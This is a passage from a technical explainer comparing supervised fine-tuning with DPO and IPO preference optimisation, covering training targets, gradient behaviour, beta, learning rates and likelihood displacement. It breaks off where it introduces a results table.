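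The DPO loss splits in the same way. Suppose labellers prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and the policy's margin implies a probability $q$. The average loss on that pair is the entropy of the label plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, each read as a distribution over two outcomes. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the closed-form optimum makes $q$ equal $p$ for every pair. Both losses thus minimise a KL divergence from the data to the model, over answers for SFT and over preference labels for DPO.

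### Three answers to one prompt

This example reuses the prompt "The sky is", with reference probabilities of 0.2 for "blue.", 0.3 for "grey." and 0.5 for "green.". The rewards are now 1, 0 and 0, so labellers care only whether the answer is "blue.". The reference model generates the two answers in each pair independently, and labellers choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model.

An answer's win rate is the probability that it beats a random opponent. "Blue." meets another "blue." 20% of the time, which is a coin toss, and otherwise wins with probability 0.731. Its win rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685. The same calculation gives 0.454 for each of the other two. Since an answer can appear in either position, its share of the chosen answers is

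$$p_{\text{chosen}}(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \times \text{win rate}(y)$$

SFT on the chosen answers aims at these shares.

| Answer | Reference | SFT on chosen answers | DPO, beta 1 | DPO, beta 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blue." | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.405 | 0.649 |
| "grey." | 0.300 | 0.272 | 0.223 | 0.132 |
| "green." | 0.500 | 0.454 | 0.372 | 0.220 |

Labellers prefer "blue." to either of the other two answers 73% of the time, but the SFT target gives "green." the highest probability because the reference model wrote it so often. DPO with beta at 1 gives "blue." the highest probability by a small margin.

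In this example, the SFT target happens to equal the DPO target when beta is about 2.4. The reward has only two levels, so each method multiplies the odds of "blue." by a single factor, which is 1.51 for SFT. With three or more levels, generally no beta makes the two targets equal.

### Why SFT on the winners can at most double a probability

A win rate can't exceed 1, so an answer's share of the winners can't exceed twice its reference probability. The exact limit is slightly lower because an answer can only win a pair that contains it. In the example, 64% of the pairs don't contain "blue.", so its share would be 0.36 even if it won all the others.

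The ceiling matters most for rare answers. If the reference model gives an excellent answer a probability of one in a million, SFT on the winners aims at no more than two in a million. DPO has no such limit. If that answer's reward is 1 higher than every other answer's and beta is 0.1, DPO aims to multiply its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. But only about two pairs in a million would contain the answer, so a real dataset would probably have no evidence about it.

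The ceiling applies to one round of SFT on pairs from the reference model. A developer can sample new pairs from the trained policy and repeat the process. If the labeller always picks "blue.", the probability of that answer would rise from 0.2 to 0.36 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.83 after three. If skilled writers supply the demonstrations instead, SFT aims at the writers' distribution, which the reference probabilities don't limit.

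If the developer used SFT on the chosen answers to create a substitute reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues did, that model would already give "blue." a probability of 0.274. DPO with beta at 1 would then aim at 0.506 for "blue." instead of 0.405. This procedure uses the preference labels twice, first to select the answers for training the reference model and then in the DPO loss.

### What beta changes at the optimum

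The two DPO columns in the table fit the labels equally well. At the target, the margin equals the reward gap, so with either value of beta the policy predicts a 73% probability that labellers prefer "blue." The lowest achievable loss is also the same. An unrestricted policy can fit the labels equally well with any beta, so a developer can't choose beta by checking which value fits best.

Beta determines how far the policy should move in response to a given preference. With beta at the common default of 0.1, the target probability for "blue." is 0.9998, so a 73% majority among labellers becomes near-certainty in the policy. The SFT loss has no corresponding setting, so developers who want a sharper target have to change the data.

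### One pair with a certain label

These targets assume that the data show how often labellers prefer each answer. A preference dataset often has only one label per pair, and the loss treats that label as certain.

Suppose the data consist of one pair, with "blue." chosen and "green." rejected. The SFT loss on the chosen answer is zero only if "blue." has a probability of 1. The DPO loss can be written as

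$$\log\left(1 + \left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss approaches zero as the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. With beta at 1, a policy that says "blue." 99.9% of the time and "green." about once in 10,000 has a loss of 0.00004. A policy that says "grey." 99% of the time, "blue." 1% and "green." once in a million has the same DPO loss. The SFT loss is 0.001 for the first policy and 4.6 for the second. The DPO loss can approach zero even when the chosen answer's probability does too, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks faster.

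No finite margin minimises the DPO loss on this pair. In general, the best margin for an unrestricted predictor is the logarithm of the preference odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of labellers who prefer the chosen answer (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*). The best margin is 1.4 if $p$ is 80%, 4.6 if it is 99%, and infinite if it is 100%.

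Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a weakness of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer always beats another, DPO's target distribution gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of beta, because the implied reward gap is infinite and the KL penalty can't offset it. Small samples make this worse because they can make an uncertain preference look certain. If 80% of labellers would prefer an answer, three random labellers will all prefer it 51% of the time.

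RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is milder in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### IPO and its finite target margin

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. They keep the KL-regularised objective but replace the Bradley-Terry reward with the answer's win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise presents IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so reward gaps stay finite and beta keeps its effect. The target is proportional to

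$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(\text{win rate}(y)/\beta\big)$$

SFT on the winners multiplies the same reference probabilities by twice the win rate, without the exponential.

The choice of reward also changes how much a strong majority counts. Raising the share of labellers who prefer an answer from 99% to 99.9% increases a log-odds reward by 2.3, about as much as raising the share from 50% to 91%, but it increases a win-rate reward by only 0.009.

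As with DPO, developers can train on pairs directly. For each pair, the IPO loss is

$$\Big(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The margin is beta times the difference in log-ratios, so this loss pulls every pair's margin towards 0.5. Raising the margin above 0.5 increases the loss, whereas in DPO a larger margin always reduces it. If labellers disagree about a pair, some copies of it pull the margin towards 0.5 and others towards −0.5. When a prompt has only two answers, the margin that minimises the loss is the share of labellers who prefer the first answer, minus one half.

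| Share preferring the first answer | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and labellers always prefer the first. IPO aims at a probability of 0.62 for that answer when beta is 1, and 0.51 when beta is 10. DPO aims at a probability of 1 in both cases.

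Azar and colleagues tested this on small problems where the policy was a list of probabilities. In one, each pair of three answers was compared once, and the labels gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top answer for every value of beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when beta was large. In another, 1,000 answers were equally good and the data held 1,000 random comparisons. The right policy was the uniform reference, but DPO pushed answers that happened to lose their comparisons down to probabilities as low as $e^{-57}$. Raising beta brought IPO close to uniform but barely helped DPO.

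IPO's advantage doesn't necessarily carry over to language models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 25.1% and IPO 20.4%. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 28.9% and IPO 26.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. One possible reason is that developers stop training long before DPO's margins become extreme. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a common safeguard.

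Like DPO, IPO doesn't determine the probabilities of answers missing from the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for DPO in general, and Azar and colleagues show that IPO has infinitely many optima when the data omit an answer that the reference model can give. The original KL-regularised objective has a single optimum because its penalty covers every answer.

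### When the policy can't represent the target

A real network can't set each answer's probability independently, so the closest fit DPO can reach may only approximate the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues call DPO misspecified in that case.

They show that this can fail badly, using an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives the answers equal probability. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C.

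Labellers prefer A to C because A's reward is 1 higher. With beta at 1, the DPO loss on those pairs is lowest when $\theta$ is 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.24 for C. B is the best answer, but its probability has fallen from a third, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. Maximising the KL-regularised objective over the same policies would give a $\theta$ of about −1, a probability of roughly two thirds for B and an average reward of 2.42.

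A different mix of pairs would help. If most comparisons were between A and B, DPO would raise B's probability. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, since the example already assumes unlimited data with accurate preference probabilities. A broader reference model wouldn't help either, since the current one already gives every answer a probability of one third. The coverage condition from the previous section guarantees convergence only if the policy can represent the optimum.

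The problem also affects SFT. Training on the winners of the same comparisons would use only A and C, with A making up 73% of the data. The available policy with the lowest SFT loss gives B a probability of about 0.04, which is even lower. SFT wasn't meant to recover a reward, but its result also depends on what the network can represent and which pairs the developer collected.

It is harder to establish how much this matters for large networks. Gopalan and colleagues work out the general theory mainly for large values of beta, where the policy stays near the reference model and its implicit rewards can be approximated as linear. They also propose AuxDPO, which adds trainable correction terms to the implicit rewards. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with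 AuxDPO. The larger gain with AuxDPO is consistent with misspecification limiting DPO's performance, but AuxDPO also adds variables and a penalty to the loss, so the gain could have other causes.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Even an unrestricted policy can't fit every set of preferences. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. These preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C, but under the Bradley-Terry model no set of rewards produces these percentages. The reward gap between A and C would have to be larger than the gap between B and C, so labellers would have to prefer A to C more than 99% of the time.

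Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of answers (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Differences between rewards cancel around such a loop, so the sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Here the sum is about 4.6. They bound the loss that DPO cannot remove by two terms, one that shrinks as the network grows and one that depends on the triangle sums and does not shrink. They describe their analysis as complementary to that of Gopalan and colleagues, who assume Bradley-Terry preferences and restrict the policy.

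DPO still has a target in such cases. If each pair consists of two independent draws from one distribution, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows that each answer's win rate must equal the win rate implied by the policy. The answer with the highest win rate therefore gets the highest implicit reward. With uniform sampling, that answer is B, which has a win rate of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for A, because it beats C so reliably. If the reference model is also uniform, the targets of DPO, IPO and SFT on the winners all make B the most probable answer, even though a slight majority of labellers prefer A to B.

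### Does the reference model have to be good already?

Yang and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if, for every pair in the data,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

This inequality holds exactly when the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other. In their view, the derivation of DPO relies on this condition without stating it.

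The claim holds in the three-answer example. When beta is 2, the left side of the condition is −0.92 for "blue." against "green." and the right side is −0.5, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum gives "blue." a probability of 0.292, "grey." 0.266 and "green." 0.443, so it ranks "green." above "blue.", the answer that labellers prefer.

But this policy also minimises the DPO loss. Its log-ratios are 0.378 for "blue." and −0.122 for "green.", and multiplying their difference of 0.5 by beta gives a margin of 1. The policy therefore predicts that labellers prefer "blue." 73% of the time, which is correct, as are its predictions for the other pairs. The preferred answer must have the higher log-ratio, but not necessarily the higher probability. Azar and colleagues prove the equivalence without any such condition, and their result covers preferences that break the Bradley-Terry model, provided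 that some finite reward function minimises the reward-modelling loss.

The two optima are therefore equivalent whether or not the condition holds. The condition does determine whether their shared target ranks answers as people do. Yang and colleagues are right that the target may not, and Wills and colleagues also note this.

It is less clear that a policy should always rank whole answers this way. Suppose each token contributes about −2 to an answer's log-probability, and the preferred answer has 200 tokens while the rejected one has 20. Their log-probabilities are then about −400 and −40. With beta at 0.1, the condition requires a reward gap of more than 36, and labellers would have to be virtually unanimous to produce a gap that large. The condition would fail for most pairs like this one because any particular long text is improbable.

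The concern is stronger for answers of similar length. DPO training can stop at a policy that has improved on the reference model but still favours the rejected answer. How likely this is depends on how strongly the reference model favours that answer. With beta at 0.1 and a reference log-probability gap of −2, the loss is still 0.60 when the policy makes the two answers equally probable, so further training can reduce it substantially. With a gap of −50, the loss at that point is only 0.007, so further training can reduce it very little.

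Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimisation (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from the margin inside the sigmoid, so the policy must favour the chosen answer more strongly to reach the same loss. In their comparison, CPO scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.6% on Arena-Hard, against 25.1% and 28.9% for DPO. CPO is designed to produce a different policy from ordinary RLHF, so these results don't show that DPO fails to match RLHF.

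### How the choice of pairs moves the target

The target of SFT on the chosen answers depends on how the pairs are sampled. If the developer draws pairs uniformly from "blue.", "grey." and "green." instead of sampling them from the reference model, the SFT target changes from 0.274, 0.272 and 0.454 to 0.436, 0.282 and 0.282. The DPO target doesn't change, because the same policy fits every pair, however often each pair appears. This is true as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, the pairs cover every answer and the policy can represent the optimum.

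IPO lacks this stability even under the Bradley-Terry model, because an answer's win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose 90% of the sampled answers are nonsense with a reward of −5. "Blue." and "grey." both beat nonsense more than 99% of the time, so the gap between their win rates shrinks from 0.231 to 0.027. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target then multiplies the odds of "blue." against "grey." by 1.3, instead of by 10 without the nonsense. DPO's target multiplies them by 22,000 in both cases.

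Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that IPO keeps answers in the right order under any sampling distribution if preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. The relative probabilities can still change with the sampling distribution. Under further conditions on the preferences, sampling more of the higher-ranked answers widens the gaps between them and makes the policy less diverse.

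For arbitrary preferences, the order is no longer guaranteed. Chen and colleagues show that when one answer beats every other answer in a majority of comparisons, no fixed sampling distribution always makes IPO rank it first, although a distribution chosen for the particular preferences can. In the example with A, B and C, uniform sampling favours B, but if 99% of the sampled answers are A, A has the highest win rate. Finding such a distribution requires some knowledge of the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

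The dependence grows when developers train in rounds, sampling new pairs from the latest policy and updating the reference model each time. Each round changes the target of the next. Chen and colleagues prove that, with aggressive updates and pairs drawn mostly from the current policy, repeated IPO can oscillate without settling if preferences are cyclic. It can collapse onto a few answers if preferences are strongly ordered. They find similar behaviour in DPO and identify settings under which the process converges.

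## How does one gradient step differ?

The previous section described where training would end under ideal conditions, but a real run takes a limited number of small steps. The gradient of the loss sets the direction of each step. It contains the rate at which the loss changes as each model parameter increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

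### The two gradients

For SFT on an answer $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y) = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For DPO, write $m$ for the margin, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of this with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin contains four log-probabilities, but the two from the reference model are constants and have no gradient. The gradient of the margin is therefore beta times $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

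$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_l)\big]$$

A DPO step is an SFT step on the chosen answer combined with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, and a single number scales both. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in that number is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong label. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a measure of how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. (An appendix to their paper prints the two rewards the wrong way round inside the sigmoid, which would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already gets right. The main text has the correct order.)

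The reference model appears in the gradient only inside $m$. For a single pair, changing the reference model changes the length of the step but not its direction. Over a batch, it can also change the direction, because it changes the pairs' relative weights. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the choice of reference model has no such effect on the first step, since every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$.

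Getting from DPO to SFT means removing both the rejected answer's gradient and the weight. Removing the reference model alone isn't enough.

| Removed from the DPO gradient | What is left |
| --- | --- |
| The reference model | Chosen minus rejected, with a weight that depends on the policy's own log-probability gap |
| The whole weight | Chosen minus rejected, with the same weight for every pair |
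| The rejected answer's gradient | SFT on the chosen answer, with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
| The rejected answer's gradient and the whole weight | SFT on the chosen answer |

### How the weight changes

In the single-pair example from the first section, beta is 0.1 and the margin rises from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and falls to 0.1 × 0.269, or about 0.027. At a margin of 5 it would be 0.0007. If the margin became negative, the weight would rise but stay below beta, so even a badly misordered pair would have less than twice its starting weight.

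The weight depends only on the margin, so at a margin of 1 it is 0.027 whether the chosen answer has become more or less probable.

SFT gives every example an outer weight of 1, or the same divisor for every token if the program averages over a batch. It slows down in another way, which becomes visible one level down, at the logits. A logit is the raw score that the network gives to a vocabulary token before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. If the network gives token $v$ a logit $z_v$ and a probability $p_v$, and the demonstration's next token is $y$, the derivative of the SFT loss is

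$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of the demonstrated token in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this difference between prediction and target the prediction gap and treats it as the source of the force behind each update.

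SFT pushes a token's logit up less as the model learns to predict that token. When "blue" has a probability of 0.5, the strength of the push is 0.5, and at a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01. The strength is set separately for each token, so the surprising words in a demonstration change the model much more than the predictable ones. DPO instead uses one weight for the whole pair of responses.

### Why lowering a probability needs the weight

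The reversed SFT step on the rejected answer lacks this slowdown. It pushes the rejected token's logit down with a strength of $1 - p_y$, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, rising from 0.5 when the token's probability is 0.5 to 0.99 when it is 0.01. The push weakens only when the outer weight shrinks.

Rafailov and colleagues tried training without that weight, in a baseline they call Unlikelihood. It maximises the log-probability of the chosen answer and minimises that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. When the coefficient is 1, its gradient is just the bracketed term in the DPO gradient.

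After training, the chosen answer in the worked pair has a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −50. If the rejected answer's log-probability drops by another 10, to −60, the DPO loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127. A further drop of 10 lowers it only to 0.049. The unlikelihood loss falls by 10 each time, and it can keep falling at that rate because a log-probability has no lower limit.

In the summarisation task, the baseline produced nonsense. Given a Reddit post by a man whose date hadn't answered his messages, the model wrote "girl" followed by a long run of the word "when". For a post about accidentally kicking an old woman, it wrote a few words about her tripping and then the same repetition. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to unconstrained likelihood minimisation. They kept the baseline in their simpler experiment on the sentiment of film reviews but left it out of the summarisation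 and dialogue comparisons.

The nonsense output without the weight fits the gradient well, but it doesn't show which part of the weight prevents the failure, because removing the weight removes the sigmoid, beta and the reference model together. A version without only the reference model would still have a sigmoid that shrinks as the policy separates the two answers. The result is therefore better evidence for using some weight that shrinks than for using DPO's specific weight.

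### Which tokens the step trains

Suppose the chosen answer is "It is blue" and the rejected one is "It is green." The terms for "It" and "is" are the same in both log-probabilities because the same text precedes them. They cancel in the margin, so they contribute nothing to the DPO gradient. DPO on this pair therefore can't teach a model to open its answers with "It is", but SFT on the chosen answer trains both words.

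The cancellation matters most for pairs made by small edits. If someone corrects one word at position 150 of a 200-token answer and uses the original as the rejected version, the first 149 tokens drop out of the DPO loss. In SFT on the corrected version, most of the loss terms come from text that the correction didn't change.

Only the shared opening cancels exactly. The full stop at the end of both answers does not cancel exactly, because the model predicts it after "blue" in one and after "green" in the other. Averaging over tokens also breaks the cancellation when the answers differ in length. With 20 tokens in the chosen answer and 25 in the rejected one, each shared token keeps a coefficient of 1/20 − 1/25 = 0.01. Swapping the lengths would make the coefficient −0.01, and the step would lower the probability of the shared opening.

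At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding context is still the same for both. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term shared by the whole vocabulary, so subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels that term and leaves $z_w - z_l$, the preferred token's logit minus the rejected token's. DPO therefore raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and has no direct effect on the other logits at that position.

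The earlier example with three answers shows the consequence if each answer is treated as a single token whose logit can move independently. SFT trains on "blue", and DPO trains on "blue" as the chosen answer and "green" as the rejected one. With a learning rate of 1 for SFT and 16 for DPO (beta = 0.1), one step brings "blue" to almost the same probability under both methods.

| Answer | Start | Logit change, SFT | After SFT | Logit change, DPO | After DPO |
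| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "blue" | 0.200 | +0.8 | 0.459 | +0.8 | 0.459 |
| "grey" | 0.300 | −0.3 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.309 |
| "green" | 0.500 | −0.5 | 0.312 | −0.8 | 0.232 |

SFT lowers the probability of both "green" and "grey", while DPO lowers only "green" and slightly raises "grey". This is reasonable given the data, because a demonstration of "blue" counts against every other answer, whereas the preference pair contains no information about "grey".

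After the answers diverge, each position belongs to only one answer, and DPO again affects every logit there. It pushes in the same direction as SFT on the chosen answer and in the opposite direction on the rejected answer. In a real network the logits share parameters, so a step that targets two logits will usually move others as well.

### Why descriptions of beta conflict

In DPO, beta has two effects, which hold at different points in training. Rafailov and colleagues introduce it as the parameter that controls how far the policy deviates from the reference model, so a larger beta should mean a smaller change. Beta also multiplies the gradient, so increasing it should make each step bigger.

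A margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios when beta is 0.1, but only 2 when beta is 0.5. With the larger beta, the gradient starts out larger and shrinks much sooner.

| Difference in log-ratios | Weight, beta 0.1 | Weight, beta 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

The two weights are equal at a difference of about 5. Below that difference, plain gradient descent moves the policy faster with the larger beta. A developer who raises beta to keep the model close to the reference and then stops training early could end up with a model further from the reference than a smaller beta would have produced.

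Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent, though. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an adaptive optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of its recent values. Multiplying every gradient by 5 also multiplies this divisor by 5, so the step stays almost the same. The common optimisers Adam and AdamW have the same property. When Rafailov and colleagues raised beta from 0.1 to 0.5 for summarisation, they kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$. The higher beta made the first gradient five times as large for the same pairs, but RMSprop would have cancelled nearly all of that increase.

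Gradient clipping is one exception to this cancellation. Many training programs shrink the gradient when its overall length exceeds a limit, before the optimiser uses it. A larger beta makes the gradient exceed that limit more often.

An adaptive optimiser can't cancel the differences in weight between pairs. With beta at 0.1, a pair that the policy hasn't yet learned, with a log-ratio difference of 0, has about twice the weight of a pair with a difference of 10. With beta at 0.5, it has about 75 times the weight. Under RMSprop or Adam, beta therefore mainly controls how soon a pair stops contributing much to the gradient as the policy learns it. These optimisers also make the weight less effective at slowing the whole run. If all the pairs' weights shrink together, the optimiser's divisor shrinks too and partly restores the step size, so developers also need to lower the learning rate over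 time or stop training early.

### Learning rates

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Bo Wang, Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common learning rates are $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, which is 40 times lower. Beta can't explain the gap, because multiplying the gradient by 0.05 would call for a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent and no particular adjustment under an adaptive optimiser.

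A more likely explanation is that large steps are riskier in DPO. The program computes the weight before the step, so an overshoot doesn't affect the weight until the pair comes up again. The margin also adds up changes over whole answers, so a single step can move it a long way when answers are long. And DPO usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so a large step can damage more of what the model has learned.

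A learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is conventional, but some developers use very different ones. In the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yue Wang, Qizhou Wang and colleagues used that rate for Pythia-2.8B, $10^{-5}$ for Llama3-8B and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-1.7B, all with beta at 0.1. They used larger batches at the higher rates, which usually makes larger steps safer, but the batch size grew only 16-fold from the lowest rate to the highest, while the learning rate grew 100-fold.

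Bo Wang and colleagues argue that the usual SFT learning rate is too high. They derive the SFT loss from an objective that includes a KL penalty towards the starting model. In the resulting loss, the starting model's log-probability is an added constant, so it disappears on differentiation and the gradient has no term that keeps the policy near the starting model. They propose a smaller learning rate as a substitute. The reference log-probabilities in DPO are also constants, but they are inside the sigmoid, so they still affect the weight that scales the gradient. A lower learning rate is a cruder constraint because it shortens every step equally, however far the policy has already moved.

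They tested the idea by lowering only the SFT learning rate, to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, and then running DPO with unchanged settings. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. The SFT models themselves improved by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. The lower rate didn't always help, since Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9% when they used SimPO instead of DPO. The results support trying a lower SFT learning rate before preference training, but they don't establish that the missing KL term explains the benefit, because a lower rate changes many other things about the starting model.

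### The two halves of the DPO gradient over a run

The DPO gradient is the sum of a positive half, which raises the probability of the chosen answer, and a negative half, which lowers the probability of the rejected one. To measure what each half contributes during training, Yue Wang and colleagues collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. They then estimated, at earlier checkpoints, whether a small step along each half would have made those answers more probable. Their score is the dot product of that half's gradient and the gradient of the SFT loss on the final answers. A positive score means that the step moves the model towards its final answers.

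They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final answers, and the negative half did not clearly move it towards them. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the positive half at first moved both models towards their final answers while the negative half moved them away, and later the two halves swapped roles. The swap also appeared when they trained Qwen on fresh pairs sampled from the current policy, although they did only one such run.

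The score doesn't measure whether the final answers are good, so a half that points away from them could still be useful. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed each half while its score was negative. Removing the negative half early in training, which amounts to SFT on the chosen answers with DPO's weight (the third row of the table of removals above), lowered the win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval. Removing the positive half later in the run also lowered it. They conclude that each half restrains the other.

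They then built a version of DPO that starts with only the positive half and gradually shifts to the negative one. With Llama3-8B, standard DPO beat the SFT model 67.1% of the time, and the new version beat it 69.5% to 77.5% of the time, depending on the schedule for the shift. GPT-5.5 was the judge, and the win rates were not corrected for length. The size of the gain is uncertain because language models used as judges can favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

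## Why can DPO lower the probability of the chosen answer?

Half of the DPO gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer, yet that probability often falls during training. As the first section showed, the loss can still decrease when this happens, because the margin grows even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

That makes likelihood displacement possible, but it doesn't explain why it happens. Raising the chosen answer would improve the loss just as well, and in the simplest case a DPO step can't do anything else. Take one-token answers whose logits can all move independently. The step raises the chosen token's logit by some small amount $\delta$, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves the others alone. If the two tokens have probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$, the chosen token's log-probability changes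 by about

$$\delta\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

which is always positive. Longer answers behave the same way if every position has its own logits, because after the answers diverge, the chosen answer's positions receive only the SFT part of the step. A single pair can therefore lower its own chosen answer only through parameters that tokens or positions share.

### Overlapping gradients

Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $s_w - s_l$. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive what this does to each answer. For DPO, with $\delta$ now standing for the learning rate times the pair's weight, the changes are

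$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx \delta\,\big(\|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx \delta\,\big(s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2\big)$$

The term $\|s_w\|^2$ comes from the part of the step that raises the chosen answer's log-probability. The term $s_w \cdot s_l$ is the side effect on the chosen answer of lowering the rejected one, and it is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen answer's log-probability falls when $s_w \cdot s_l$ is larger than $\|s_w\|^2$. Even then, the gap between the two log-probabilities still grows by $\delta\,\|s_w - s_l\|^2$, so the loss decreases.

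For the chosen answer's probability to fall, the two gradients must overlap and the rejected answer's gradient must be the longer one, because the dot product of two gradients of equal length can't exceed their squared length. Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has length 1, the rejected answer's has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. Their dot product is then 1.5, so the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.5$\delta$ and the rejected answer's by 7.5$\delta$.

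The gradient for the rejected answer can easily be longer than the gradient for the chosen one. The SFT push is weak on well-learned tokens and the reversed push is strong on improbable ones, so a model already trained with SFT on the chosen answers can have a short gradient for them and a long one for the rejected answers. Long rejected answers also tend to have longer gradients because they contribute more tokens.

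Overlap is also common. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for Llama 3-8B after SFT and found it positive for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback. This is unsurprising, because the two answers in a pair can be identical or nearly so. In one pair shown in the paper, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." In another, both answers give the same fact about Dan getting a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds only that Dan is the protagonist.

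### One prompt and one token

Researchers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens, and the SFT phase before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tested whether any of these was necessary for it to occur. They took prompts from a dataset of statements that a model agrees or disagrees with in a single token. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt.

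The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the tokens whose probability rose.

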